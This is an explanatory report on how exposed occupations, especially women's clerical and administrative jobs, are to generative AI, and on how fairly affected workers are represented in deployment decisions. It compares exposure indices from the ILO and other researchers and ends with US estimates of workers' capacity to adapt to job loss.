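# Whose interests are represented when AI is brought into exposed occupations

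## Who decides, and how to tell whether a group is underweighted

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech or computer code from written instructions in ordinary language. Office work consists largely of reading, writing and sorting information, so employers can use this software in many clerical, customer-service and administrative jobs, and women hold a large share of those jobs. Deployment means both the decision to use an AI system in a workplace and the terms of its use. Someone has to choose the system and decide which tasks it will do and what happens to the people who did those tasks before. Whether the people most affected carry enough weight in deployment is partly a question of fairness, but answering it first requires knowing who is affected and how.

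### Exposure, automation and assistance

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that generative AI could do or help with. To estimate it, researchers usually use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks, and ask whether an AI system could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues established this method in 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate the tasks. A task scores 1 if an AI model alone could save that much time, one half if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of its tasks' scores.

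The weight of one half given to tasks that would need new software is a convention, and changing it changes how exposed a job appears. Suppose a payroll clerk spends 40% of the week on tasks that score 1, another 40% on tasks that would need new software, and 20% on tasks that AI cannot speed up. The clerk's exposure is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6, but it would be 0.4 if software that nobody has built yet got no weight and 0.8 if it got full weight. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) re-estimated exposure with seven models that anyone can download and adjusted the results to data on actual use. They counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark at the usual weight of one half, but more when they included only direct exposure. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the weight expresses how much unrealised potential ought to count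 today. Anyone who refers to "the exposed workers" has therefore already made a judgement about who belongs to the group.

A high exposure score does not mean that a job will disappear. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) uses "displacement" only for a net fall in demand for labour, after accounting for both the tasks AI takes over and the productivity it adds. Much depends on how the employer uses the system. AI can automate a task, as when software handles a customer's call from start to finish, or assist with it, as when software drafts a reply that an agent corrects and sends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes this distinction in its measure of exposure. It counts a task only where it sees enough people using Claude for it at work, and gives automated use full weight and assistance half. By that measure, data entry keyers are 67% covered, and customer service representatives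 rank second among all occupations, behind programmers. The figures leave out what people do with rival products.

Fully automating a task can help or hurt the person who does the rest of the job. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that the result depends on which tasks disappear. According to MIT Sloan's account of their work, which covered more than 300 occupations between 1980 and 2018, jobs that lost simple tasks became more specialised and often better paid, though fewer people did them. In jobs that lost expert tasks, wages tended to fall as more people moved in. Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers. Satellite navigation automated the knowledge of local streets that had set them apart, and the trade ended up with lower wages and many more drivers. Established drivers lost and newcomers gained. Generative AI may divide the established workers and newcomers in an occupation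 in the same way, which would make it harder for anyone to claim to speak for all of them.

### Why women hold so many of the exposed jobs

Men and women are spread unevenly across occupations, a pattern called occupational segregation. In a March 2026 brief, the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, attributes this to discriminatory social norms, unequal care responsibilities and policies that do not fully address the needs of either sex. Care duties, for instance, steer people towards jobs with predictable hours. Women are heavily concentrated in jobs such as secretary, receptionist and payroll clerk, where many tasks are routine and easy to write down as rules, while more men work in construction, manufacturing and the manual trades. As a result, female-dominated occupations are almost twice as likely to be exposed to AI as male-dominated ones.

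Women are underrepresented among the people who develop AI. The ILO reports that they made up about 30% of the world's AI workforce in 2022, only four percentage points more than in 2016.

### Where a deployment takes shape

Most of the decisions that matter to an individual worker are made inside the firm, where senior managers choose a product, usually with their technical staff and the vendor. According to *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), managers, vendors and technical teams settle how people and the system will interact before workers can consent or take part, especially in roles with low bargaining power. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society, similarly complains in *AI is Reshaping our Jobs* that company leaders often look only at what the tool can do, but it gives no figure for how often this happens.

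Collective bargaining can give workers a say in how AI is used. A union and an employer negotiate a collective agreement, a binding contract on pay and conditions that can also cover AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that NewsGuild, a North American union of journalists, has agreements on human oversight of AI-assisted journalism. Workers without a union have no one to bargain for them, and even a union doesn't always get to bargain over the decision itself. The US Supreme Court held in 1981, in First National Maintenance v. NLRB, that an employer must bargain over the effects of closing part of its business but not over whether to close it.

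Some countries legally require employers to involve their staff. The weakest duty is to inform workers, a stronger one is to consult them before deciding, and the strongest is to obtain their consent. Spain chose the weakest duty for algorithms. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that a 2021 law requires employers to inform employee representatives of the rules behind systems that influence working conditions, access to employment or job retention. In other countries, these rights may belong to a works council, which a firm's employees elect and whose agreement may be required on some matters. Temporary and outsourced staff often have weaker links to such bodies, or none.

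Technical standards are written much further from the workplace. In the European Union the important ones are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Products that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. Many of the experts on the drafting committees work for companies, partly because companies have the technical knowledge and can pay for the time. A standard will rarely determine whether a firm buys an AI system, but it can determine what records the system keeps and how easily staff can overrule it.

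Legislators and ministries set the limits for everyone else, while employers' associations, technology firms and unions compete for their attention. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) finds that governments across regions tend to approach AI through innovation policy, training and broad principles, and less often through its effects on working conditions. It singles out Uruguay as a positive example. A 2025 law there gives people who work through digital platforms minimum pay, a written explanation of automated decisions that affect their conditions, and the right to bargain collectively.

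### Who ought to have a say

One benchmark for fair representation is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its most expansive reading in 2007. As Fung and Gray (2024) summarise it in *The All-Affected Principle*, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. The political scientist Robert Dahl had earlier thought the principle very likely the best general rule of inclusion available, but he pointed out that it might entitle Latin Americans to vote in US elections and people who pay more tax to a greater say.

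Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that electorates follow territory only because neighbours used to be the people with whom one had the most frequent, deep and certain dealings. On this view, distant people who now have such dealings have the same claim to be included. Goodin is writing about governments, but other theorists apply the principle to companies. Applied there, his argument would give a call-centre agent abroad, whose job depends on a head office's choice of software, the same kind of claim as a colleague at head office.

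Christiano (2024), in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, proposes that people's say should be proportionate to their legitimate stakes, and explains why labour markets tend to produce the reverse. Whoever can more easily do without an agreement has more power over its terms. A worker who needs the wage to pay the rent has more at stake than an employer who can hire someone else, and so has less power. Unemployment insurance, regulation of working conditions, rules that favour union bargaining and German-style codetermination, in which workers share in company decisions, can each correct some of this imbalance.

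If people's influence over a decision should be proportionate to their stakes in it, somebody must assess those stakes. Goodin warns that asking people to report their own would invite them to exaggerate. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss an alternative in which each person gets the same total voting power to distribute across many decisions. That could suit a parliament, but it would do little for a secretary whose employer opens one decision a decade to staff.

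Fung and Gray also report deeper objections from the political theorist Anna Stilz, who argues that a vote is poor protection for a minority that will always lose it, and that universities, churches and companies can legitimately govern themselves without being directly democratic. Joseph Carens raises another objection in his work on migration, where he holds that the content of decisions matters more than who takes part. This applies to work too, since a clerk may benefit more from generous retraining that nobody consulted her about than from a consultation that changes nothing.

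A second benchmark would give the decision to people with relevant expertise. The case for this is strong when the question is whether a system makes dangerous mistakes. But a receptionist knows which calls go wrong on a Monday morning, and the engineer who knows the system may not. Relying only on technical experts also means that groups underrepresented in their profession are underrepresented in the decision. *The Gender Code* (2025) reports that the gender gap in AI talent in the European Union is wider than in the labour market generally. Some questions, such as how far to trade jobs against cost, have no technical answer. Christiano argues in *Fairness, Efficiency and Corporate Governance* that people should use their own judgement to make the basic choices about how they live and work with others, rather than leave those choices to experts.

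Owners and managers have the third claim. They put up the money, they answer to courts and regulators when something fails, and a firm that cannot adopt useful technology may lose the jobs anyway. These are good reasons to give them a large say, and probably the final one on many matters. The case for giving them the only say is weaker, because workers are also harmed by bad decisions and, unlike shareholders with broad portfolios, cannot easily spread the risk.

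These benchmarks don't assume that exposed workers want to keep AI out. In sessions Partnership on AI ran with companies, deep concern about job security came up alongside hopes of handing over menial tasks and gaining time for strategic work. The ILO expects AI's most widespread effect to be on job quality, for better or worse. Workers' interest therefore often lies in the terms of adoption, including which tasks the system takes, how closely it monitors people, and who receives the savings. Customers may gain from lower prices or phone service at night, but they may suffer when they cannot reach a person. Price matters a great deal to some poor customers. Shareholders include pension savers. A decision that goes against a group with a strong claim to be heard can still be fair.

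### Four tests and a ratio

The all-affected principle has a modest use that avoids most of these disputes. Fung and Gray describe it as a tripwire, which gives a reason to investigate when a decision harms people's important interests and they have no means of influencing it. Four tests serve the same purpose for a deployment or the rules that govern it.

| Test | Question | Typical pass | Typical failure |
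|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Are effects on jobs on the agenda? | Staffing, pay and retraining are open to discussion | Only privacy or the choice of vendor is |
| Presence | Do the affected have a seat? | People whom the group chose take part | A manager speaks for them |
| Say | Do they get information, consultation or agreement? | The employer must ask them, or obtain consent, before it decides | They hear after the contract is signed |
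| Effect | Did the decision change? | The employer alters, delays or drops the plan | It notes objections and proceeds unchanged |

The effect test is the hardest to apply. An employer may back away from a plan because the software failed, or soften one in advance because it expects trouble from the union, and the public record will often look the same in both cases.

A group is underweighted when it fails one or more of the tests by more than can be explained by reasons that apply equally to other groups. If a firm consults nobody about software, its receptionists and accountants have the same grievance, so this alone doesn't make the receptionists underweighted. A firm that consults its accountants but not its receptionists needs a reason for treating them differently.

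A simple measure of a group's presence is its share of the seats divided by its share of the exposed workers. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 exposed workers, 400 of them medical secretaries, and sets up a 20-seat committee on AI in which secretaries hold two seats. The secretaries are 40% of the exposed workers but hold 10% of the seats, so their ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25. They would need eight seats for parity.

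Two different committees can produce a ratio of 0.25. In the first, managers and technical staff from outside the exposed group hold fifteen seats and exposed workers hold five, two of which go to secretaries. Secretaries have their full 40% share of the workers' seats, so the whole shortfall comes from management's majority, which affects every exposed occupation equally. In the second, exposed workers hold ten of the twenty seats, but secretaries still hold only two. Workers have half the seats and secretaries have half their due share of those, so the ratio is again 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Only the second committee treats secretaries worse than other exposed workers, so the ratio can't support a finding of underweighting without a comparison group.

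The denominator is questionable too. Giving a different weight to software that does not yet exist could change who counts among the 1,000. Headcount also treats all losses as equal. If each secretary had twice as much at stake as each of the other 600, secretaries would hold 800 of 1,400 units of stake, about 57%, and the ratio would fall to 0.175.

A group's influence also depends on how the committee works once the seats are filled. If it meets during clinic hours and one of the two secretaries can never attend, the ratio in practice is 0.125. If it decides by a majority of all twenty members, the two secretaries' votes can change the result only when nine or ten of the other eighteen are in favour. If it only advises the board, their votes decide nothing. Managers arrive with paid time, legal advice and the vendor's documents, while the secretaries may see the proposal for the first time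 at the meeting. Even eight seats would not help the secretaries much if the only item on the agenda were which of two transcription products to buy.

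## Which jobs are exposed, and who holds them

Comparing a group's share of the seats with its share of the exposed workers requires a count of those workers. One widely quoted count comes from the ILO, which worked with NASK, Poland's National Research Institute, to publish an index in May 2025 of how far generative AI could automate the tasks in occupations around the world.

### How the ILO scores a job

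The international classification of occupations, ISCO-08, sorts work into 436 occupations but gives little detail on the tasks inside them. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ILO's researchers therefore used Polish data, which list 29,753 tasks, or about 68 for each ISCO-08 occupation. The researchers asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a representative sample of 2,861 of these tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers used the corrected ratings to train a model to predict scores for tasks in general. They then combined the task scores into a score for each occupation.

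Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of how researchers measure exposure, warn that people who rate their own tasks may overstate what AI can do because they fear for their jobs, or understate it because they don't know the technology. AI experts may be too optimistic about progress in their field. The ILO used ratings from both groups and several AI tools to balance out their disagreements. It called these tools "impartial arbiters", according to *ILO Working Paper*, a summary from the European University Institute. The tools also extended the human ratings to the remaining tasks. Workers rated fewer than one task in ten, so most of the index is extrapolated from human ratings by AI systems estimating what AI can do.

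A secretary's job can illustrate the steps. The scores below are invented and range from 0 (AI can do none of the task) to 1 (AI can do all of it). A real job description would list many more tasks.

| Task | Where the score comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typing up minutes | Workers rate it 0.60, experts 0.80; the AI tools settle on 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Drafting routine letters | The model predicts it from similar tasks | 0.70 |
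| Arranging meetings | The model predicts it from similar tasks | 0.55 |
| Keeping files in order | The model predicts it from similar tasks | 0.60 |
| Receiving visitors | Workers rate it 0.10, experts 0.20; the AI tools settle on 0.15 | 0.15 |

The five scores average 0.55. If the ILO had kept the workers' two ratings, the average would be 0.51, and with the experts' ratings it would be 0.57. The choice could change the average by more than this, because the model learns from the settled ratings when it scores the other three tasks.

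The ILO then groups the occupations into six categories (Gmyrek, *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*): not exposed, minimal exposure, and four "gradients" of rising exposure. An occupation's gradient depends on its average score and on how evenly the scores are spread across its tasks. In Gradient 4, the highest, nearly every task scores high. Jobs that mix highly exposed tasks with tasks AI can barely do rank lower. The secretary in the example still receives visitors, so part of the job would remain even if software took over the typing. A typist whose five tasks all scored 0.55 would have the same average but no low-exposure task to fall back on.

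### Counting jobs and counting occupations

*Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that about 25% of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the top gradient, where AI could do most of the tasks. In the other exposed jobs, AI could do some of the tasks. People who keep these partly automated jobs may still end up with fewer responsibilities, stagnant wages and less security, according to an ILO warning reported by UN News (2025).

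Exposure rises with national income, from 11% of jobs in low-income countries to 34% in high-income ones. Europe and Central Asia have the widest gap in exposure between women and men, because many women there do clerical work and digital technology is widespread. Fortune (2025) reports that 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's in high-income countries are in the top exposure gradient. If such a country employed equal numbers of women and men, women would hold 73% of its top-gradient jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, three of whom work at the ILO, put high exposure in rich countries at 8.5% of women's jobs and 3.9% of men's, which would make women's share 69% on the same assumption.

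The ILO's March 2026 brief grouped occupations by the sex of most of their workers and found that 29% of female-dominated occupations were exposed, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. In the highest exposure categories, the shares were 16% and 3%. These are shares of occupations, not of workers, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one.

The share of female-dominated occupations that are exposed can differ greatly from the share of women in those occupations who work in exposed ones. Suppose a country has ten female-dominated occupations and three of them are exposed. If each of the three employs 100,000 women and each of the other seven employs 300,000, the exposed occupations make up 30% of the ten but employ only 12.5% of the women. If each of the three employs 300,000 and each of the other seven employs 100,000, the exposed occupations employ 56% of the women. These percentages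 exclude women who work in any other occupation.

Some readers of the ILO brief misreported its finding. DevelopmentAid's headline, *ILO warns generative AI threatens women's jobs at nearly twice the rate*, presents a finding about occupations as one about women's jobs. Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, confuse exposure with job loss. They cite the ILO as predicting that female-dominated jobs are twice as likely "to be replaced", when the ILO found that they are almost twice as likely to be exposed.

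The ILO's announcement of the brief does not state what share of workers must be women for an occupation to count as female-dominated. It also puts exposure in high-income countries at 41% of jobs, seven percentage points above the 2025 figure, but does not explain the difference. The gap could come from differences in method or in the countries covered, so it does not by itself show that exposure grew over those ten months.

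### Why the gap differs between countries

Murugan and colleagues applied the ILO's occupation scores to employment data from 141 countries. A country's exposure is the average score of its occupations, weighted by the number of people in each. This is Σ(c × e) ÷ Σc, where c is the number of workers in an occupation and e is its score. The same formula works for women and men separately.

In a hypothetical country with only two occupations, clerks have an exposure score of 0.50 and farm workers have a score of 0.15. If 40 of every 100 working women are clerks, women's exposure is (40 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.15) ÷ 100 = 0.29. If 10 of every 100 working men are clerks, men's exposure is 0.185. Because the formula gives everyone in an occupation the same score, the whole gap comes from how many women and men do each job. The formula cannot reflect differences in what women and men do within an occupation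 or in how their employers treat them.

Murugan and colleagues found that women were more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries they could compare. The median gap was 13.7% of national exposure. In the Philippines, women score 0.296, about a third higher than men at 0.221, and in Jamaica the difference is larger still. Differences between the sexes in white-collar employment explain about half of the variation in the gap across countries, and adding sales work raises that to 88%. Shop work therefore matters nearly as much as office work to this result, although most public discussion is about offices.

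The exceptions include India, where women score 0.200 and men 0.224, and Pakistan, where women score 0.197 and men 0.234. More employed women in these countries work in agriculture and household businesses. Their low scores are hardly good news, since they partly reflect how few women have office jobs. If more women moved into those jobs, their exposure would rise along with their pay.

The ILO's March 2026 brief likewise found women more exposed than men in 88% of countries. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because both studies use the ILO's occupation scores, although Murugan and colleagues' main results held when they repeated their analysis with other scores. Their method is also coarse, because internationally comparable employment data sort workers into only 40 broad groups, one of which includes both lawyers and musicians. Their analysis leaves out China, Canada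 and Saudi Arabia.

Australian data provide a check independent of the ILO. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, scored every occupation in the country for its potential to be automated by AI. Switzer's *Three charts that show how female-dominated jobs are actually the most exposed* (2026), an article first written for The Conversation, reports that 15 of the 20 most exposed occupations are female-dominated. In five of those, women make up at least 80% of workers. The 20 include secretaries, receptionists, bookkeepers and payroll clerks. Financial dealers are the only male-dominated occupation among them. Of the 20 least exposed occupations, 17 are male-dominated.

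A list of 20 occupations has the same weakness as the ILO's percentages, but the article also gives a figure for jobs. Almost one in five working women in Australia do clerical and administrative work, and women hold more than 70% of those jobs. Policymakers may overlook this because women also make up most of the workforce in child care, nursing and aged care, where AI can do much less.

### When the exposed workers are men

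The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that women and men face roughly the same occupational exposure to AI overall. This is consistent with the ILO's findings because the ILO's index covers only generative AI. AI in general also includes systems that recognise images, forecast demand or control machines, and many of the jobs they affect are done mostly by men.

In *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, Cerquitelli (2026) found that female-dominated occupations were more exposed to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, while exposure to broader AI innovation was more concentrated in male-dominated occupations.

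How a measure is built largely determines which kind of exposure it captures. The economist Michael Webb, for example, searched AI patents for pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and compared them with the pairs in descriptions of occupational tasks. A job scores high if inventors have patented AI that does what its workers do. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues credit this method with capturing technology that already exists, though it can miss meanings that a pair of words does not convey. Patents cover every kind of AI, so patent-based measures give no special weight to writing and speech.

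Another approach starts from human abilities. Edward Felten and colleagues had experts judge AI's progress in areas such as image recognition and language, and online workers judge how closely each area relates to abilities such as oral expression or arm-hand steadiness. An occupation's score, known as AIOE, depends on how much it relies on those abilities. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) uses AIOE to compare the most and least exposed quarters of occupations. In the most exposed quarter, 53% of workers were women and 71% held a college degree, compared with 29% and 9% in the least exposed quarter. Typical hourly pay was nearly twice as high in the most exposed quarter.

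Women's share falls from 73% in the ILO's top gradient to 53% here. The figures cover different countries and groups of different sizes, so the technology explains only part of the drop. The ILO's top gradient is a narrow group with a lot of clerical work, while a quarter of all occupations includes many graduate jobs that women and men share more evenly. The two types of score rank occupations in broadly similar order. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between AIOE and a measure of exposure to language models. The cutoff a researcher chooses can therefore matter as much as the score.

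The choice of measure affects how many seats women would need for parity. On a 20-seat committee made up entirely of exposed workers, they would need about 15 by the first measure and 11 by the second. If 11 women sat on the committee, the firm could claim parity and a union could object that women were four seats short, each citing a respectable study.

Robots affect a different set of workers. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) reports that exposure to robotics is 1.11 standard deviations above the average in occupations with the fewest women and 0.48 below it in those with the most. For now, 18% of workers are in industries highly exposed to robotics, compared with 43% in industries highly exposed to AI. But workers exposed to robotics are a useful comparison. If a company negotiates with its warehouse staff over robots but tells its secretaries about transcription software only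 after buying it, it is treating two exposed groups differently, and the group it negotiates with is probably mostly male.

### Exposure at the bottom of the pay scale

Exposure scores tend to be higher in well-paid occupations, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found when they compared measures from many studies. Cerquitelli's results suggest that this pattern holds much more for men than for women. In male-dominated occupations, exposure was concentrated among the higher-skilled and better paid, while in female-dominated occupations low-paid jobs were about as exposed as high-paid ones. The overall pattern can therefore make AI look like a problem mainly for lawyers, analysts and managers.

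If that is right, an average across all workers hides a group of women who are exposed without the pay that usually goes with exposure. Cerquitelli concludes that these women may face more of the kinds of AI associated with automated tasks, lower wages and limited career progression. The exposure pattern comes from the data, but the conclusion about wages and careers is less certain because it draws on other research.

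*A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues, 2025) covers six economies at different income levels. In most of them, a larger share of women than of men worked in exposed occupations, which made women both more likely to benefit from AI and more vulnerable to disruption.

Whether low-paid workers appear exposed also depends on whether a researcher measures what AI could do or what people already use it for. Mouchel and colleagues found that 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers were in occupations scoring above 0.5 on the 2023 benchmark, compared with 0.5% on their own adjusted index. They attribute most of the proportional drop to their adjustment for actual use of Claude, whose users are disproportionately well-paid knowledge workers. They point out that a programme for exposed workers would direct more of its money to higher-paid people if it used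 the adjusted index. They recommend the unadjusted version for measuring what AI is capable of.

The same problem may affect the count of women. Murugan and colleagues cite research showing that women are less likely than men to adopt AI at work. A receptionist who never opens a chatbot does not appear in the usage data, but her employer can still buy a system that answers the phone. Measures based on workers' use may therefore understate exposure in the jobs where the employer, rather than the worker, will decide how AI is used.

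### What a score cannot show

An exposure score describes what is technically feasible. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stress that such measures ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how quickly firms adopt a technology. For example, a system may cost more than the clerk it would replace, or customers may refuse to talk to it. Scores also go out of date as AI improves. Since the ILO published its index in spring 2025, AI systems have become much better at carrying out a series of steps without help, so arranging meetings would probably score higher today.

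A single score for an occupation hides differences between the people in it. If one secretary from the earlier example spends 60% of the day receiving visitors and divides the rest equally among the other four tasks, her time-weighted exposure is 0.35. A colleague with the same job title who never sees a visitor and spends equal time on the four office tasks has an exposure of 0.65. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that an IT developer's work may also differ substantially between the United States and India. Similarly, an index based on Polish tasks may not accurately describe secretaries in other countries.

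Averages can also mislead when tasks must be done in sequence, as Murugan and colleagues acknowledge. AI may complete the whole sequence or get stuck at one task, so two occupations with the same average can fare very differently. For example, a claims clerk might read a form, check it against a policy, and phone the customer if something is missing. If software can handle the first two steps but not the call, the clerk keeps the job and may process more claims.

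AI also affects workers whose own exposure scores are low. People who lose a highly exposed job look for another one, often in a similar occupation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that an occupation closely connected to highly exposed ones may be more affected than its own score indicates. Even if AI can do very little of a medical receptionist's work, the receptionist's pay could fall if many former data entry clerks apply for such jobs.

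Some of the people affected live in a different country from the exposed job. Murugan and colleagues recalculated national exposure to include remittances, the money that migrants send home. Tajikistan's own exposure is 0.222, below average, but many Tajik families depend on wages earned in Russia, where exposure is higher. Counting that income raises Tajikistan's figure to 0.300. Exposure rose in 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10% of national income. The usual channels of representation don't reach a Tajik family whose income depends on a Russian employer's plans.

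Finally, an exposure score does not measure how well a person would cope with losing the job, or whether jobs are already disappearing. Smith (2026) found in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that employment in the more exposed occupations in the United States has grown more slowly for women than for men, but exposure alone does not establish that AI is the cause.

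### Gender beyond the occupation

Almost all these measures account for gender only through a person's occupation. Seo and Chung argue that this is too narrow, and that AI's effects on women will be strongest where occupation combines with other disadvantages. They begin with two mechanisms: AI systems trained on existing data can absorb and amplify bias against women, and unpaid care work leaves women less time to learn new skills, including how to use AI. The ILO also notes that AI systems have disadvantaged women in recruitment, pay decisions and credit scoring. AI can therefore harm a woman whose job has an exposure score of zero, for instance when software ranks her job application below a man's.

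Seo and Chung expect these mechanisms to operate in four areas, the first of which is access to the technology. They report that women use generative AI less than men, partly because they rate their own competence lower and are more aware of the risks. If promotion increasingly goes to people who use AI well, this gap could hold women back even in occupations where AI assists workers rather than replacing them.

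Encouraging women to use AI more may not be enough, because of how organisations respond when they do. Seo and Chung cite a study in which UK evaluators saw identical CVs written with the help of AI. The evaluators were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's, and they tended to see the man's use of AI as initiative. Managers also encourage men more than women to use AI. Training courses for secretaries, a common remedy, do not address managers who think less of secretaries for using AI.

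The third area is the value that employers place on work done mainly by women. Seo and Chung argue that employers tend to see "supporting" work as more completely replaceable. If a mostly female occupation and a mostly male one have the same exposure score, an employer may still automate the female one first because the employer underrates the part that AI can't do. In the earlier example, that part would be the secretary's handling of visitors, which may include calming an angry client or knowing whom to interrupt. Seo and Chung's argument is theoretical, and it remains plausible but unproven without a direct test that compares what employers did with equally exposed occupations.

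Their fourth area is the employment contract. Women hold a disproportionate share of part-time, fixed-term, low-paid and gig jobs, which Seo and Chung call "outsider" jobs, and employers are more likely to cut these than permanent posts when they adopt AI. An agency receptionist and a permanent one have the same exposure score, but the firm can let the agency receptionist go by not renewing her assignment. Seo and Chung also expect employers to respond to AI by hiring fewer people on standard contracts. Some of those who lose out would then be people who would have applied for jobs that are never advertised, and they have no colleagues, union or works council to speak for them.

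## Who could recover, and what employment data show so far

An agency receptionist and a software developer both have jobs that are highly exposed to AI, but the developer will probably recover more easily from losing theirs. Adaptive capacity is how well workers could cope with losing their job, judged by savings, age, transferable skills and local job openings. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates it for 356 occupations that employ 95.9% of the US workforce. The paper does not try to predict who will lose a job.

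### How the index works

Manning and Aguirre combine four measures of each occupation. One is savings, which they define as a typical worker's wealth, excluding homes, vehicles and businesses, minus unsecured debt such as credit card balances. Savings give workers time to look for a suitable job. There is little evidence that the extra time leads to better pay, but savings protect living standards. In one Danish study, households that lost a job cut their spending by 30% of the lost income, and liquid savings supplied half of the cushion they provided for themselves.

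The index measures age by the share of workers who are 55 or older. Americans aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs in the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find another job than those aged 35 to 44. Losing a job at 23 can also hold down pay for decades, so Manning and Aguirre tested other versions that include the share of workers under 25. The index measures location by the average number of workers per square mile in the areas where members of the occupation work. This density is a proxy for local openings of every kind, so it does not show whether nearby employers are hiring clerks.

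The measure of transferable skills compares each occupation's skills and activities with those of every other occupation. It gives more weight to possible destinations that are large or growing:

T = Σ(n × s × (1 + g)) ÷ Σ(n × (1 + g))

Here n is the number of jobs in a destination occupation, s is its similarity to the worker's current occupation, and g is its projected growth from 2024 to 2034. Suppose a clerk could move into only two occupations. Bookkeeping has 1 million jobs, a similarity of 0.9 and a projected fall of 10%. Care work has 3 million jobs, a similarity of 0.4 and projected growth of 20%. The clerk's score is (0.81 + 1.44) ÷ (0.9 + 3.6) = 0.50. Without the projections, it would be 0.525, because bookkeeping, the closer match, is projected to shrink.

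Manning and Aguirre put dollars, ages and densities on one scale by converting each measure into a z-score, the number of standard deviations an occupation lies above or below the average. They limit extreme values, reverse the sign for age, average the four z-scores with equal weights, and rank the occupations by the result. An occupation with a score of 22 has a higher average capacity than 22% of US workers. They chose equal weights for simplicity and acknowledge that the four components may not matter equally.

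### A software developer and an office clerk

The z-scores below are invented, but they show how the index separates two workers in exposed jobs.

| Component | Software developer | Office clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| Transferable skills | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Location | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Age (sign reversed) | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Average | +0.90 | −0.45 |

Leaving age out would raise the clerk's average to −0.30 and barely change the developer's. Their order would stay the same, but the clerk's distance from any cut-off depends on which factors the average includes.

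In the real index, general office clerks have an exposure of 50% and a capacity score of 22. Web developers, whose work is similar to that of software developers, have an exposure of 64% and a capacity score of 97. Anyone who looked only at exposure would worry more about the web developers. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a version for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) also place software developers in the group with high exposure and high capacity.

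Exposure and capacity have a correlation of 0.502, mostly because people in exposed occupations tend to have more savings. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) repeated the analysis with public data instead of commercial data and got 0.474. Administrative support is the exception. It has the highest exposure of any major occupational group, at 0.525, but its average capacity is only 0.360, compared with 0.734 for professional and managerial work.

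These averages are a poor guide to any one clerk's ability to recover. A 30-year-old in a large city may have several employers to choose from, while a 59-year-old colleague may have paid off her house. The index leaves out home equity, so the house doesn't raise her score. It also leaves out union representation, which could affect a worker's severance and the help she gets finding another job.

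A more serious weakness is that most of the underlying evidence comes from plant closures and other local job losses, after which related occupations remained stable. If AI cut demand for secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks at the same time, the jobs each group would be most likely to move into would be shrinking too. Manning and Aguirre add that an influx of clerical workers could change job prospects in child care.

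Retraining is one way for exposed workers to recover. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.6 million spells of training in US public programmes between 2012 and 2023. It found that training raised the earnings of workers from highly exposed occupations substantially on average, compared with similar workers who had received only help with their job search. Nearly all of this training took place before employers had generative AI, so the findings are weaker evidence about which skills will pay now.

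### Two counts of the same workers

Manning and Aguirre call an occupation highly exposed if its exposure score is in the top quarter, which means at least 46%. Capacity is high if it is above the median and low if it is in the bottom quarter. Their working paper of 9 January 2026 and the Brookings version of 21 January give the same counts. Their chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a book from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives smaller counts.

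| | January 2026 versions | Book chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations covered | 356 | 300 |
| Share of workforce covered | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| Highly exposed workers | 37.1 million | 34.7 million |
| With above-median capacity | 26.5 million | 23.9 million |
| With low capacity | 6.1 million | 3.3 million |
| The rest, in between | 4.5 million | 7.5 million |

The order of the two versions is uncertain. NBER's page for the Manning and Aguirre working paper lists the chapter as forthcoming, which would make the chapter the later publication. But a bibliographic record dates the chapter to 2025, and the January paper acknowledges feedback from the book's editors. The smaller count therefore probably comes from an older draft that was published later.

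Neither abstract explains the difference. The chapter covers fewer occupations, but that alone probably doesn't explain it, because the chapter's middle group is 3 million larger. If both versions use the same cut-offs, most of the missing 2.8 million were probably close to a cut-off and fell on the other side of it.

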